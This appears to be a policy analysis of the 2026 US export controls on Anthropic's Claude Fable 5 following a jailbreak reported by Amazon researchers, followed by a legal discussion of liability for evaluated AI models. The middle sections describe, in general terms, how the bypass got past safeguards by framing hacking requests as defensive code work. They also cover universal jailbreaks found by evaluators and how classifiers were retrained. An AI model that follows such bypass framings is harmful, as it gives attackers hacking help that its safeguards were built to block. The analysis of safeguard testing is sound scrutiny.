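In June 2026 the US government imposed export controls on Claude Fable 5 because of a jailbreak, and the model went offline for almost three weeks. According to *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026), the government had never before used export controls to halt a commercial AI model already in wide public use. Neither the government nor Amazon, whose researchers reported the jailbreak, appears to have published the evidence. The public record consists largely of Anthropic's statements and remarks by unnamed officials.

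### The executive order and the launch

On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI and security. It called for a voluntary framework that would let developers give the government access to a model up to 30 days before release. It also told the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency to develop a classified process for measuring models' hacking ability, according to *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026). These are capability tests, so they don't cover safeguards. The NSA's director decides when to share the results with developers and researchers.

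Anthropic launched Fable 5 a week later, on 9 June. When its classifiers flag a request as related to hacking, they pass it to a weaker model, Opus 4.8. In the launch post, Anthropic reported that an outside bug bounty had produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours. It said outside red teams hadn't found one that worked on long agentic tasks either, although UK AISI had "made progress towards one" in a brief first round of testing. It also reported that a partner had sent Fable 5 harmful hacking requests, both plainly and with 30 public jailbreaks, and that the model complied with none. The partner's test closely resembles CAISI's test of GLM-5.2 in design, but Anthropic did not identify the partner.

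A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator soon claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 and posted screenshots of answers on hacking, chemistry and explosives. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Anthropic replied that some of the answers had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general, public information. Anthropic may well be right, but it was judging an attack on its own product.

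### Four days from launch to shutdown

Amazon called administration officials on the evening of Thursday 11 June to share its researchers' report, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and sells access to its models. Nolan cites a Politico report that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model, but Amazon would not discuss the details.

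The two sides disagree about what happened on Friday. White House adviser David Sacks wrote that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused (Nolan). A source close to the company told Fox Business that Anthropic had never refused to fix anything (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). The source said the first call contained no details, only a demand to take the model down within 90 minutes. Both accounts could be partly true if Anthropic refused to withdraw the model and did not yet know what it needed to fix.

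The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 that afternoon. It required a licence before Anthropic could give Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to any foreign national anywhere, including inside the US. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave no basis for the restrictions in the letter, according to a Bloomberg report in News Times, *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). He cited laws on civilian technology that an adversary's military could use for intelligence.

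### What did Amazon's researchers find?

Katie Moussouris has given the most detailed outside description of Amazon's report. She runs the security company Luta Security and sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee. Anthropic gave her the report and asked for her opinion. In *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she writes that she appears to be the only outside expert to have read it.

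By Moussouris's account, the researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused a direct request for a security review but complied with a request for ordinary defensive work on the code. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts for testing the repairs. Moussouris argues that this was not a bypass, because defenders need this help every day.

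Her objection has merit, since the same answer can help a defender repair a flaw and an attacker exploit it. But Fable 5's safeguards were supposed to block some requests of this kind, and a request that gets past them is a bypass even if the answer does little harm. Anthropic itself called Amazon's technique a bypass. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company explained that its classifiers have a "safety margin" of probably harmless requests that they deliberately block, and it placed the technique within that margin.

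Anthropic's description of the findings also changed. On 12 June, the company said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had reviewed a demonstration that identified "a small number of previously known, minor vulnerabilities". On 30 June it added that in one case Fable 5 had produced code showing how to exploit a flaw. The first description also does not clearly fit the planted flaws, because a model has to find a newly planted flaw by reading the code, whereas it may recognise a published one from its training data. Anthropic may have been describing a separate demonstration, but people who read only its first statement would have thought the report less serious than it was.

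### Did the bypass open up Mythos 5?

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model, so officials worried that someone who got past Fable 5's safeguards might reach the hacking abilities Anthropic had reserved for selected defenders. An official told Axios that no other model surpassed the standard Mythos had set. According to CyberScoop, the administration reasoned that if American researchers could jailbreak the model, foreign adversaries could too.

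Reports differ on how much of the Mythos model Amazon had accessed. Axios' sources said "portions", while Fox Business reported that Amazon and five other companies had unlocked its full hacking abilities. Semafor's sources said the government suspected that a group linked to China had already used the jailbreak. Nolan notes that the evidence for this was unclear, and Anthropic said the White House had never raised the matter with the company.

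Anthropic replied that weaker models could do the same things. In its tests, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. Every model it tried, including the much weaker Haiku 4.5, could also produce the exploit demonstration. Anthropic doesn't say how many attempts these models needed or whether it told them where to look.

If Anthropic's tests were sound, the outputs in Amazon's report gave attackers nothing they couldn't get elsewhere, but the tests don't show what else the technique could have produced. Both a weak model and an unlocked Mythos 5 can find simple flaws, so finding them doesn't show how much of the model's capability Amazon had unlocked. A better test would apply the technique to flaws that Mythos 5 can find and Opus 4.8 can't. If Fable 5 found them, the officials would have been right to worry, whereas if the classifiers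 blocked the attempts, Anthropic could fairly call the jailbreak narrow. Neither side has published such a test. Anthropic says the technique exposed no "unique Mythos-level cyber capabilities", but readers can't tell whether it tried the technique on harder targets or only looked at the outputs Amazon reported.

About 100 security professionals signed an open letter against the controls, Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune. They argued that Mythos-class models are good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". Because the signatories know the field, their letter is decent evidence that many models can review code in this way. It is not an independent check of Amazon's findings, because Moussouris says the other signatories hadn't read the report. Officials also distrusted Moussouris. According to Kahn, one of them described her to Axios as a "radical Democrat", which has no bearing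 on whether she described the report correctly.

### The government's reasons

Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export control office, gave the fullest on-the-record account a month later. According to S&P Global (2026), he told a House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". When a member asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said that assessment was the job of another part of the department, CAISI.

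Kessler did not say what CAISI had tested, or when. Less than a day passed between Amazon's call and the letter, so any government test of this jailbreak must have been quick unless officials had the report earlier. "Our evaluation" could also mean an earlier assessment of the model's hacking ability. In a letter on 18 June, four members of Congress from both parties had asked which technical evaluations and red-team reports the order was based on, who had prepared them, and whether the department had held other models to the same standard. The office of Rep. Liccardo (2026) published that letter as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*.

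The order also had defenders outside government. Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* argues that if officials believed a jailbreak could give foreigners dangerous abilities, the cautious course was to stop the exports first and settle the technical merits later. An ability that reaches a foreign intelligence service can't be recalled, so waiting two weeks for a careful test might have been too long. But the same reasoning would justify suspending any powerful model after any reported jailbreak, because nobody can know on the first day how far a technique extends. It better supports a pause of a few days, with a stated test at the end, than controls that last "until further notice", as Lutnick's letter put it.

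A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the controls would never have happened if Anthropic had taken the jailbreak report seriously and moved to fix the problem or pause access. If that is true, the controls were partly a response to the company's behavior, and people can't infer from them how weak the safeguards were.

### How the controls ended

On 26 June, Lutnick let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again. He wrote in a letter that "appropriate safeguards are in place", but Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that it was unclear how Anthropic had addressed the government's concerns. He left the restrictions on Fable 5 unchanged, although Fable 5 had the stronger safeguards. That makes some sense if the department was mainly concerned with who would use the model, since it could vet the users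 of Mythos 5 but not the public.

Four days later, Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes him citing his bureau's evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models, meaning the risks of the technology reaching people who shouldn't have it. According to a letter seen by Reuters and described by DW, Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, cooperate on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. The department could reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or the company broke its promises.

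These are promises about conduct, not test results. By 30 June, the government may have had good technical reasons to be satisfied, but it did not publish them. The public had to rely on Anthropic for evidence that the safeguards worked, particularly on three sentences.

### "No testers have yet been able to find a universal jailbreak"

On 12 June, a few hours after receiving the order, Anthropic wrote that the US government, UK AISI, private organisations and its own teams had attacked the safeguards for thousands of hours in total. This statement is consistent with the launch post, but it omits AISI's progress towards a universal jailbreak, which Anthropic had disclosed three days earlier.

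The omission changes what readers can infer from the hours. Suppose the total was 3,000 hours and every tester was equally skilled. By the rule of three, the average time to find a universal jailbreak would then probably be more than 1,000 hours. But if AISI's experts got partway to one in a brief test, they might have needed far less time, and other testers' unsuccessful hours would be weak evidence of how long AISI would need. Readers need to know how many hours each team spent, what builds and access each team had, and how far AISI got, but the statement includes none of this.

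On 30 June, Anthropic wrote that no universal jailbreaks for Fable 5 "have been discovered at the time of writing". This claim is broader because it covers everyone, not just the testers. A company can know only about jailbreaks that people report or its monitoring catches. The public had also had little chance to find one, because Fable 5 had been available for less than four days and then offline for more than two weeks. The public had not yet been able to test the new classifier. FAR.AI's null result from mid-July is better evidence about the relaunched model, though it covers only combinations of known techniques.

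### "Blocked in over 99% of cases"

To address the government's concern, Anthropic trained a new classifier to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report. It wrote that the classifier blocks "the specific technique" in over 99% of cases. It did not publish the number of cases or describe how it chose them.

By the rule of three, about 300 attempts without a failure would support the figure, and one failure would raise the number needed to 473. Anthropic apparently saw some failures, or at least expects them, since it says the model may give information too vague to help an attacker in a very small fraction of cases. The attempts would also have to use different pieces of code, because repeating one piece would mainly show that the classifier recognises it.

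Even if the 99% figure were well supported, it would apply only to the reported technique. In CAISI's hijacking tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, newly developed attacks succeeded far more often than old ones, which is a good reason not to extend the figure to variants. Anthropic worded its claim narrowly enough to avoid this mistake, but a headline such as "Anthropic fixes Fable 5 jailbreak" would make it.

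The 99% figure should also be reported with the rate at which the classifier flags harmless requests. A classifier that blocked every request involving code would stop the technique 100% of the time but make the product useless for programmers. Anthropic admits that the new classifier flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often, but doesn't say how much more often. Moussouris had predicted that the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed" and that any attempt would weaken the model for defenders. If the 99% figure is right, she was too pessimistic about blocking the technique, but right that doing so would make the model less useful to defenders.

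Fable 5 passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8, one of the models that Anthropic says could find the same vulnerabilities. Some users may therefore still get roughly the answer in Amazon's report. This isn't a defect if the danger lay in Mythos-level abilities, which Opus 4.8 doesn't have. But it means that a request can count as blocked even when the user gets an answer.

### "Agree that they are extraordinarily strong"

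In its third sentence, Anthropic says that researchers from CAISI, a US government centre, tested both the old and new safeguards and "agree that they are extraordinarily strong". CAISI does not appear to have said this, or anything else about Fable 5's safeguards, in its own name. In early December 2026, NIST's list of CAISI's updates went back past June 2025 and included items on models from DeepSeek and Z.ai, but none on Fable 5.

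CAISI may not have been free to comment. Gizmodo, summarising the Wall Street Journal, reported that National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross was among the officials who had directed it to stop publishing its reports. Senator Budd wrote to the White House to object on 30 June, the day Anthropic published its sentence. CAISI still published its assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, in July, with 21 pages of methods and results, while the public got only Anthropic's one sentence on the American model that the government had just restricted and released.

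Anthropic probably didn't invent the endorsement, since a false quotation would have been a foolish risk right after two weeks of negotiations with the department that CAISI belongs to. But "agree" suggests that the researchers accepted a description Anthropic had offered, possibly in conversation. "Researchers from" CAISI could mean two people or twenty, and employees' opinions are not an institutional finding. The sentence also doesn't specify what kind of attack the safeguards were strong against.

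"Extraordinarily" also implies a comparison. To support it, CAISI would need to have tested other developers' safeguards with similar effort, access and requests, and to report how much better Fable 5 did. CAISI may have such results. In the unnamed partner's test in the launch post, Fable 5 did better than Opus 4.7 and 4.8. Such a comparison would help, but the test used only public jailbreaks, so it would support only "extraordinarily strong against 30 known techniques".

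The sentence covers the old safeguards too, so CAISI's researchers may have thought the same safeguards that had led their own department to restrict the model were extraordinarily strong. The two positions are compatible, because a strong safeguard can have a narrow weakness. Kessler had named CAISI as the part of the department that assesses such risks, so its written findings would show whether the evaluators had recommended the controls or officials had imposed them for other reasons.

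The endorsement became stronger as others repeated it. Poireault (2026), *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reports that CAISI's researchers tested the new safeguards and "described them as" extraordinarily strong. This version omits the old safeguards and makes it seem that the researchers chose the words themselves. Poireault attributes the claim to Anthropic, but the heading above it reads "New US-Approved Safeguards". The Commerce Department had decided that exports no longer needed a licence, which is a much narrower kind of approval.

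### GPT-5.6 and the missing standard

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a short list of government-approved partners on 26 June, the day Commerce partly restored Mythos 5, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. It released the model generally on 9 July. By then AISI had found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of its tests.

| | Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 |
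|---|---|---|
| Who reported the jailbreak | Amazon | UK AISI |
| Breadth | Narrow, according to Anthropic; officials feared much more | Universal for hacking |
| Developer's account of the repair | Reported technique blocked in over 99% of cases | "Has worked to reproduce and mitigate" the reported jailbreaks |
| Outlook | Anthropic expects people to find more jailbreaks | AISI expects to find similar ones |
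| US action | Export controls from 12 to 30 June | Government reviews and a limited release before the general one |

On the published evidence, the government acted more harshly on the weaker finding. It may have had reasons for this. Officials had said they were concerned only with models at or above the level of Mythos, and they may have judged GPT-5.6 to be below it. OpenAI had also gone through government reviews before the release, which it called unsustainable, whereas officials felt Anthropic had been dismissive of them. It is unclear whether US officials knew of AISI's results when they approved the first partners. Without a published reason, other developers can't tell whether they should build stronger safeguards, release less capable models or be more responsive to officials.

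Anthropic argued on 12 June that if a narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model, new releases would essentially stop across the industry. AISI's record supports this. By late 2025 it had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested, so a rule that permits no jailbreaks would have kept all of those systems off the market. But officials seem to have applied a different rule, under which a jailbreak matters only if the model is dangerous enough. That rule is reasonable if someone measures both the jailbreak and the danger the model poses.

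A shared standard would have required those measurements. On Anthropic's draft severity scale, Amazon's jailbreak gets the lowest rating if weaker models can do everything it makes possible, and a high one if it gives access to most of Mythos 5's capabilities. The scale alone can't show which rating is right, but an assessor scoring capability gain would have had to run the missing test on harder targets. AISI's jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 would score high for breadth, and their overall rating would depend on how far that model's abilities exceeded those of existing tools. Officials could then have compared the two cases on the same terms, although a developer has an obvious interest in the ratings its own scale produces.

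The standard would also need rules for what follows from a rating, such as how long the developer has to make a repair, who tests it, and what result ends a suspension. The members of Congress had asked Lutnick for his criteria for restoring access. Swift (2026) reported in *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards* that in July Kessler described the restrictions as a step towards objective standards across the government. He also told the committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the path in the June executive order. So developers have a strong incentive to submit their models for formally voluntary tests, but they still don't know what level of safeguards would satisfy the government.

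## Does an official evaluation shift legal responsibility?

Suppose a government team attacks a model for two weeks and finds no universal jailbreak. The developer releases the model, and four months later a criminal jailbreaks it and uses its help to shut down a hospital's computers, and a patient dies as a result. The family could sue the developer, which would cite the government's test in its defense, or sue the government for missing the jailbreak. If the developer had advertised the test, the family might also argue that the advertisement was misleading.

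No court appears to have decided a case like this. But judges have ruled for decades on official reviews of pacemakers, aircraft, vaccines and breast implants, and those rulings are the best available guide.

### Does a good result protect the developer?

In the US, people injured by a product usually sue under state law. Federal law can override state law (pre-emption), and manufacturers have argued that a federal review of their product should block injury claims. The Supreme Court has considered this argument in two cases against Medtronic. Both depended on a 1976 statute that bars states from imposing safety requirements on a medical device that are "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones.

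In *Medtronic, Inc. v. Lohr* (1996), the U.S. Supreme Court let Lora Lohr's injury claims against Medtronic go ahead. Her pacemaker had failed in 1990, and her doctor blamed a defective lead, the wire that carries the signal to the heart. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had allowed Medtronic to sell the lead because it was "substantially equivalent" to devices on the market before the federal medical device statute took effect. The FDA spent an average of 20 hours on such a review, compared with 1,200 hours on a full premarket approval.

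The Court's reasoning depended on what the FDA had examined. The short review was "focused on equivalence, not safety", so a dangerous new device could pass if the older one was equally dangerous. The FDA had never formally reviewed the lead's design for safety or required Medtronic to use a particular design, so a Florida jury could find the design negligent without contradicting any federal requirement.

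The catheter in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008, reproduced by FindLaw) had gone through the FDA's full approval process. It burst in Charles Riegel's artery during heart surgery after his doctor inflated it beyond the pressure on its label. This time the Court blocked the claims. The FDA had found reasonable assurance that this particular design was safe and effective, and Medtronic could not make changes affecting its safety or effectiveness without the agency's permission. The Court counted the ordinary duties of negligence law as state "requirements", so a jury verdict that the catheter should have been safer would have added to the FDA's requirements.

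The Court also reasoned that the FDA weighs a device's benefits against its risks, and may approve a very risky device if the alternatives are worse. A jury, it said, sees the injured patient but not the patients the device helped.

The Congressional Research Service's *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc* explains that even full approval blocks claims only to the extent that they differ from or add to the federal requirements. In *Lohr*, the Court had allowed claims that a manufacturer broke a state duty matching a federal one, and in *Riegel* it left open whether the Riegels had such a claim.

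These cases don't establish that a long enough test creates immunity. A two-week government test can take 400 hours of work, 20 times as much as the FDA's short review, but the testers don't decide whether the model is safe enough to sell. Critics also dispute how *Lohr* described the short review. *Can What The Supreme Court Said About Device Clearance In Lohr*, a legal commentary, argues that the case involved a temporary procedure, and that the permanent one for medium-risk devices takes more account of safety. If that is right, courts should look at what the evaluators examined in each case, whatever the procedure is called.

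A voluntary AI test gives the developer much less protection than full FDA approval gave Medtronic. The developer can change the model the next day, and no federal statute makes the test a substitute for state injury law. The Court's argument that juries overlook a product's benefits doesn't apply well either, because safeguard testers measure resistance to attack and don't weigh it against the model's benefits to users such as chemistry students.

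The result could still help the developer in court. American courts usually treat compliance with a safety rule as evidence, but not proof, of reasonable care, and they might treat a good result on a serious test similarly. The result would help less if the developer had loosened the safeguards after the test.

A bad result could hurt the developer in court. If evaluators report a universal jailbreak and expect to find more, a victim's lawyer can argue that the developer knew the danger and released the model anyway. The developer would reply that it repaired the reported jailbreak, that no safeguard is perfect, and that the criminal caused the harm. No court appears to have decided how much responsibility a developer bears when a criminal jailbreaks its model, whether or not the model was officially evaluated.

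European law is also unsettled. The EU has withdrawn its proposed AI Liability Directive, and *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports renewed calls for legislation. But a revised Product Liability Directive covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Under it, injured people must prove that a product was defective but not that its maker was negligent. The maker has a defence if the defect resulted from complying with legal requirements. A developer could hardly use this defence by pointing to a voluntary test, because passing the test didn't require it to build a defective safeguard.

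### Would a licence change this?

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Such approval looks more like the FDA's full approval than a voluntary test does. But the protection in *Riegel* came from a clause Congress wrote for medical devices, and a licence without such a clause may protect the developer much less.

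Prescription drugs also need FDA approval, but the statute has no comparable clause for them. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Supreme Court let a musician who had lost an arm sue over a drug's warning label, even though the FDA had approved the label. The manufacturer remained responsible for keeping its warnings adequate.

Hashim and colleagues note that none of the three main bills before Congress in early December would override stronger state laws. The developer of a licensed model might therefore still face injury claims in state courts. The Riegels lost because a state's "requirements" were read to include its negligence law. Here the same reading could help claimants, because a federal statute that preserves stronger state requirements could then preserve negligence claims too. The outcome will depend on the statute's exact wording, which no court has interpreted.

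Earlier proposals took the opposite approach. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* describes a June 2026 draft that would have barred states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years. Injury claims might still have survived, because a general duty to take reasonable care doesn't obviously "target" AI. In July, the original FRONTIER Act proposed uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Representative Lori Trahan has since revised that bill.

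### Can an injured person sue the evaluator?

People can sue the US government for negligence only where Congress has allowed it. The Federal Tort Claims Act allows many such claims, but not those based on "discretionary functions", meaning decisions that involve policy judgement.

The Supreme Court applied this exception to safety inspections in *United States v. Varig Airlines* (1984). In 1973, a fire that began in the lavatory of a Boeing 707 had killed more than 120 people. Relatives and the airline argued that federal inspectors had certified the plane although its lavatory waste bin did not meet fire safety rules. The manufacturer was responsible for complying with the rules, and the inspectors' agency only spot-checked its work. The Court held that the agency could not be sued for choosing spot checks, or for how its inspectors carried them out under that policy, because these choices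 involved setting priorities with limited staff and money.

*Berkovitz v. United States* (1988) limited the discretionary function exception. A baby had caught polio from an oral polio vaccine and was left almost completely paralysed. His family alleged that officials had licensed the vaccine without receiving required test data, and had released a batch that failed safety standards. If so, the Court said, the exception did not protect the government, because officials have no discretion when a rule specifies exactly what they must do.

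CAISI's present tests look much more like *Varig*. If CAISI gives a team two weeks and 30 public jailbreaks, a court would probably see a choice about how to use scarce resources. But if Congress required evaluators to rerun every previously reported jailbreak before a model could be approved, and an official approved one without those tests, a victim could rely on *Berkovitz*, although the claim would have to meet other legal requirements too.

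Exact procedures make a test easier to trust and repeat, but they also make it easier to sue over, so the government has an incentive to leave them vague. It runs little risk of being sued over the voluntary federal tests of models' hacking ability. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the executive order behind these tests for letting the NSA's director both set the classified standard and decide which models meet it. An injured person would struggle to prove that the director broke a binding rule when the rule is secret and the director helped write it.

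The Act also bars claims based on misrepresentation. In *United States v. Neustadt* (1961), the Supreme Court rejected a claim by a couple who had overpaid for a house after relying on a careless government appraisal. A company that bought an AI system because of a mistaken CAISI report would probably face the same obstacle.

British law reaches a similar result for financial losses by a different route. In *Reeman v Department of Transport* (1997), the buyers of a fishing boat had relied on an official safety certificate, but the boat did not meet the stability requirements and was practically worthless. The Court of Appeal held that the department owed them no duty of care, because the certificate existed to protect people at sea, not the finances of future buyers.

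People who suffer physical injury have a better chance of establishing a duty of care. A year later, in *Perrett v Collins*, the same court held that an inspector who had certified a home-built aircraft owed a duty of care to a passenger hurt when it crashed. That case would give weak support to a claim against AISI by a victim of a jailbroken model, because the aircraft could not lawfully fly without the certificate, whereas AISI has no power to stop a release. The passenger was also in the aircraft the inspector had approved, while the victim of a misused model could be anyone. No British court appears to have decided whether AISI owes such people a duty.

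### The private certifier and the breast implants

Private evaluators don't have the US government's immunity and can face long litigation, as the German certifier TÜV Rheinland did over breast implants made by the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP). PIP secretly filled implants with industrial silicone instead of the approved kind, and hundreds of thousands of women around the world received its implants. TÜV had approved PIP's quality system, and PIP needed that approval to sell the implants in the EU. TÜV had visited the company several times, always by appointment.

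Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, argued that the certifier TÜV should have made surprise visits, tested implants and read delivery records. In 2017, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that certifiers had no general duty to do any of these things. But once they had evidence that a device might not comply with the rules, they had to do everything necessary to meet their obligations. The court left national law to determine when a certifier that failed in its duties must pay patients.

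National courts then disagreed. Germany's highest civil court rejected Schmitt's claim in 2017, although in a later PIP case it accepted that certifiers could in principle be liable to patients. In France, an appeal court cleared TÜV in 2015, but the Court of Cassation, the country's highest civil court, overturned that decision in 2018. In 2021 the Paris Court of Appeal held TÜV liable for negligence. The manufacturer had deceived TÜV, but this did not excuse TÜV from its own duty of care.

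The EU ruling suggests that the legal responsibility of an AI safeguards evaluator can depend more on how it responds to warning signs than on the original test plan. A tester hired to try 30 public jailbreaks may have no duty to invent new ones. But if the tester notices that the developer has supplied a stricter build than the one customers will use, ignoring this would be much harder to defend. The PIP rulings apply to certifiers with duties under EU medical device law, and no court appears to have extended them to voluntary AI tests.

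### The White House accord's auditors

This question will soon have practical importance in the US. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). They have since agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

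The companies must hire auditors by the end of December but don't need minimum internal standards for their safety controls until 31 January. Until those standards exist, an auditor has little to check the controls against, and a court would have trouble deciding what a careful audit should have found. An early report could describe what the company plans to do, but readers might mistake it for a judgement on the safeguards themselves.

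The auditors' liability would depend largely on who relied on their report and what kind of harm followed. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), New York's highest court refused to hold accountants liable for negligence alone to a lender who had relied on their audit, partly because an audit can reach an unlimited number of readers. Courts have been more willing to allow claims by people other than the client when the harm is physical injury. In *Hanberry v. Hearst* (1969), a woman who had slipped in new shoes sued the publisher of *Good Housekeeping* because the shoes carried the magazine's seal of approval. A California appeals court let her claim of negligent misrepresentation proceed, although the publisher had neither made nor sold the shoes.

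Hiring an auditor doesn't give the company immunity either. The accord is a voluntary promise to the White House, so it cannot override state injury law. The promise could also create a new legal risk. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive customers, and has often done so when companies broke published privacy promises. A developer that advertised an external audit but never had one could face the same kind of case.

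### May a developer advertise the result?

US medical device law is unusually clear that manufacturers may not advertise FDA clearance as official approval. In its letter clearing Lohr's pacemaker lead, quoted by the U.S. Supreme Court, the FDA warned Medtronic that the decision did not "in any way denote official FDA approval". Any statement that "creates an impression of official approval" because of the clearance would count as misbranding, which is an offence under US law. FDA regulations contain the same rule (21 CFR 807.97). Manufacturers therefore advertise these devices as "FDA cleared" and keep "FDA approved" for products that have gone through the full approval process.

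The rule covers the impression a statement gives, so a company can break it without saying anything false. A similar rule for AI would let a developer report that AISI had tested its model, but not call the model "AISI approved". It could also forbid printing a true sentence about the test beside a government crest.

No such rule exists specifically for AI safeguards. The closest American equivalent may be 15 CFR 200.113, which covers NIST, CAISI's parent agency. Under this regulation, NIST does not approve, recommend or endorse commercial products, and companies may not refer to its reports or results in advertising that implies it does. They also may not use its test results to persuade people to buy a product. NIST's technical publications commonly carry a similar disclaimer that naming a product does not imply endorsement.

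The regulation is part of NIST's rules for measurement and testing services and is much older than CAISI. No court appears to have decided whether it covers voluntary AI evaluations, or whether it would apply to a company that quotes CAISI's staff, as Anthropic did when it brought back Fable 5. NIST could settle the first question itself by writing the same restriction into its testing agreements.

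Under general consumer law, the FTC can treat a false or misleading claim of government endorsement as deceptive. Consumer law in Britain and the EU bans companies from falsely telling consumers that a public body has approved a product. These rules work well against invented approvals but are harder to apply to a true statement that leaves out the test's limits, because someone has to show that the omission misled people.

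### Should testing earn legal protection?

Some lawmakers want to offer developers a safe harbour, a rule that protects a company from some legal claims if it meets stated conditions. The US already has safe harbours for other kinds of security. Under the SAFETY Act of 2002, the Department of Homeland Security reviews anti-terrorism products and can limit what their makers owe if the products fail in an attack. A 2018 Ohio law gives companies a defence against some data breach claims if they reasonably follow a recognised security framework, such as NIST's.

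Similar proposals for AI appeared in 2025. California's SB 813, as introduced, would have given developers a defence in injury and property damage cases if a state-approved private body had certified their model. It did not pass that year. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would have protected developers from some claims over errors when professionals such as doctors used their systems, if the developers published certain technical information. It would not have required them to pass any safeguard test.

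Most of the proposals of late 2026 would instead put more legal responsibility on developers. Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). The SAFE AI Act draft would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties (Hashim et al.). It would also require models to meet government safety standards, but none of the descriptions of the bill suggests that meeting them would excuse the developer from paying for harm.

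The liability rule in the draft SAFE AI Act may not cover a hospital attacked by a jailbroken model. A model that breaks into a hospital while doing an innocent task has clearly taken an unintended action. But if a criminal jailbroke the model and told it to break in, the user intended the attack and the developer didn't. The sponsors' announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), promises civil penalties and calls the bill "a floor – not a ceiling" for state protections, but it does not explain who would pay in a case like this. The final text should specify who pays, because jailbreaks are among the most predictable ways for a model to cause harm.

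The best argument for a safe harbour is that it encourages testing. Government evaluators depend on developers' consent, and every jailbreak they find could become evidence against the developer. A cautious lawyer might advise a company to limit the testers' access or avoid written reports. Existing law only partly addresses this concern. Under the federal rules of evidence, a victim generally can't use repairs made after an injury to prove negligence, but the rule doesn't cover repairs made before anyone was hurt. A safe harbour could also reward a developer for meeting a demanding standard that its competitors ignore.

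The main argument against protecting evaluated developers from liability is that it weakens their reason to take care after the test. Suppose a new jailbreak appears, repairing the weakness costs $2 million, and leaving it alone creates a 5% chance of $100 million in harm. A developer that must pay for the harm expects to lose $5 million by doing nothing, so it makes the repair. With full immunity, it would save $2 million by doing nothing, so unless it feared for its reputation or licence, it would skip the repair and leave the public with the extra risk.

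A safe harbour also has to specify which version it protects. Full FDA approval covers a fixed design, which works for a catheter, but AI developers need to repair safeguards within days. If every change ended the protection, developers would hesitate to make repairs. If the protection covered every version sold under the same name, it would soon include systems that nobody had tested. The FDA also continues to supervise devices after approval. Manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries, and the FDA must withdraw approval from a device that it finds unsafe, whereas a voluntary AI test creates neither duty.

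Immunity after a null result from a short test would be especially hard to justify, because the evidence is weak. If the government were also immune, the patient's family would have nobody to sue. A narrower rule could keep most of the benefit. Congress could stop claimants from using a developer's cooperation with testers as evidence of negligence, but still let them prove that a known jailbreak went unrepaired. It could also let courts presume that a developer took reasonable care with the tested version, until the result expired or a serious new jailbreak became known. A developer that had misled the testers would lose the presumption. Developers would then have reason to accept testing and to keep repairing their safeguards afterwards.

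## How should a public statement be worded so that readers are not misled?

Consumer law can punish a misleading claim about an official test, but only after people have read it and perhaps acted on it. Evaluators can prevent some of the damage if they know how readers are likely to misunderstand their statements. Nobody appears to have tested how readers interpret statements about AI safeguards, but researchers have studied what people think drug approvals and climate forecasts mean, and whether websites with a privacy seal are as trustworthy as the seal suggests.

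### How people misread official words

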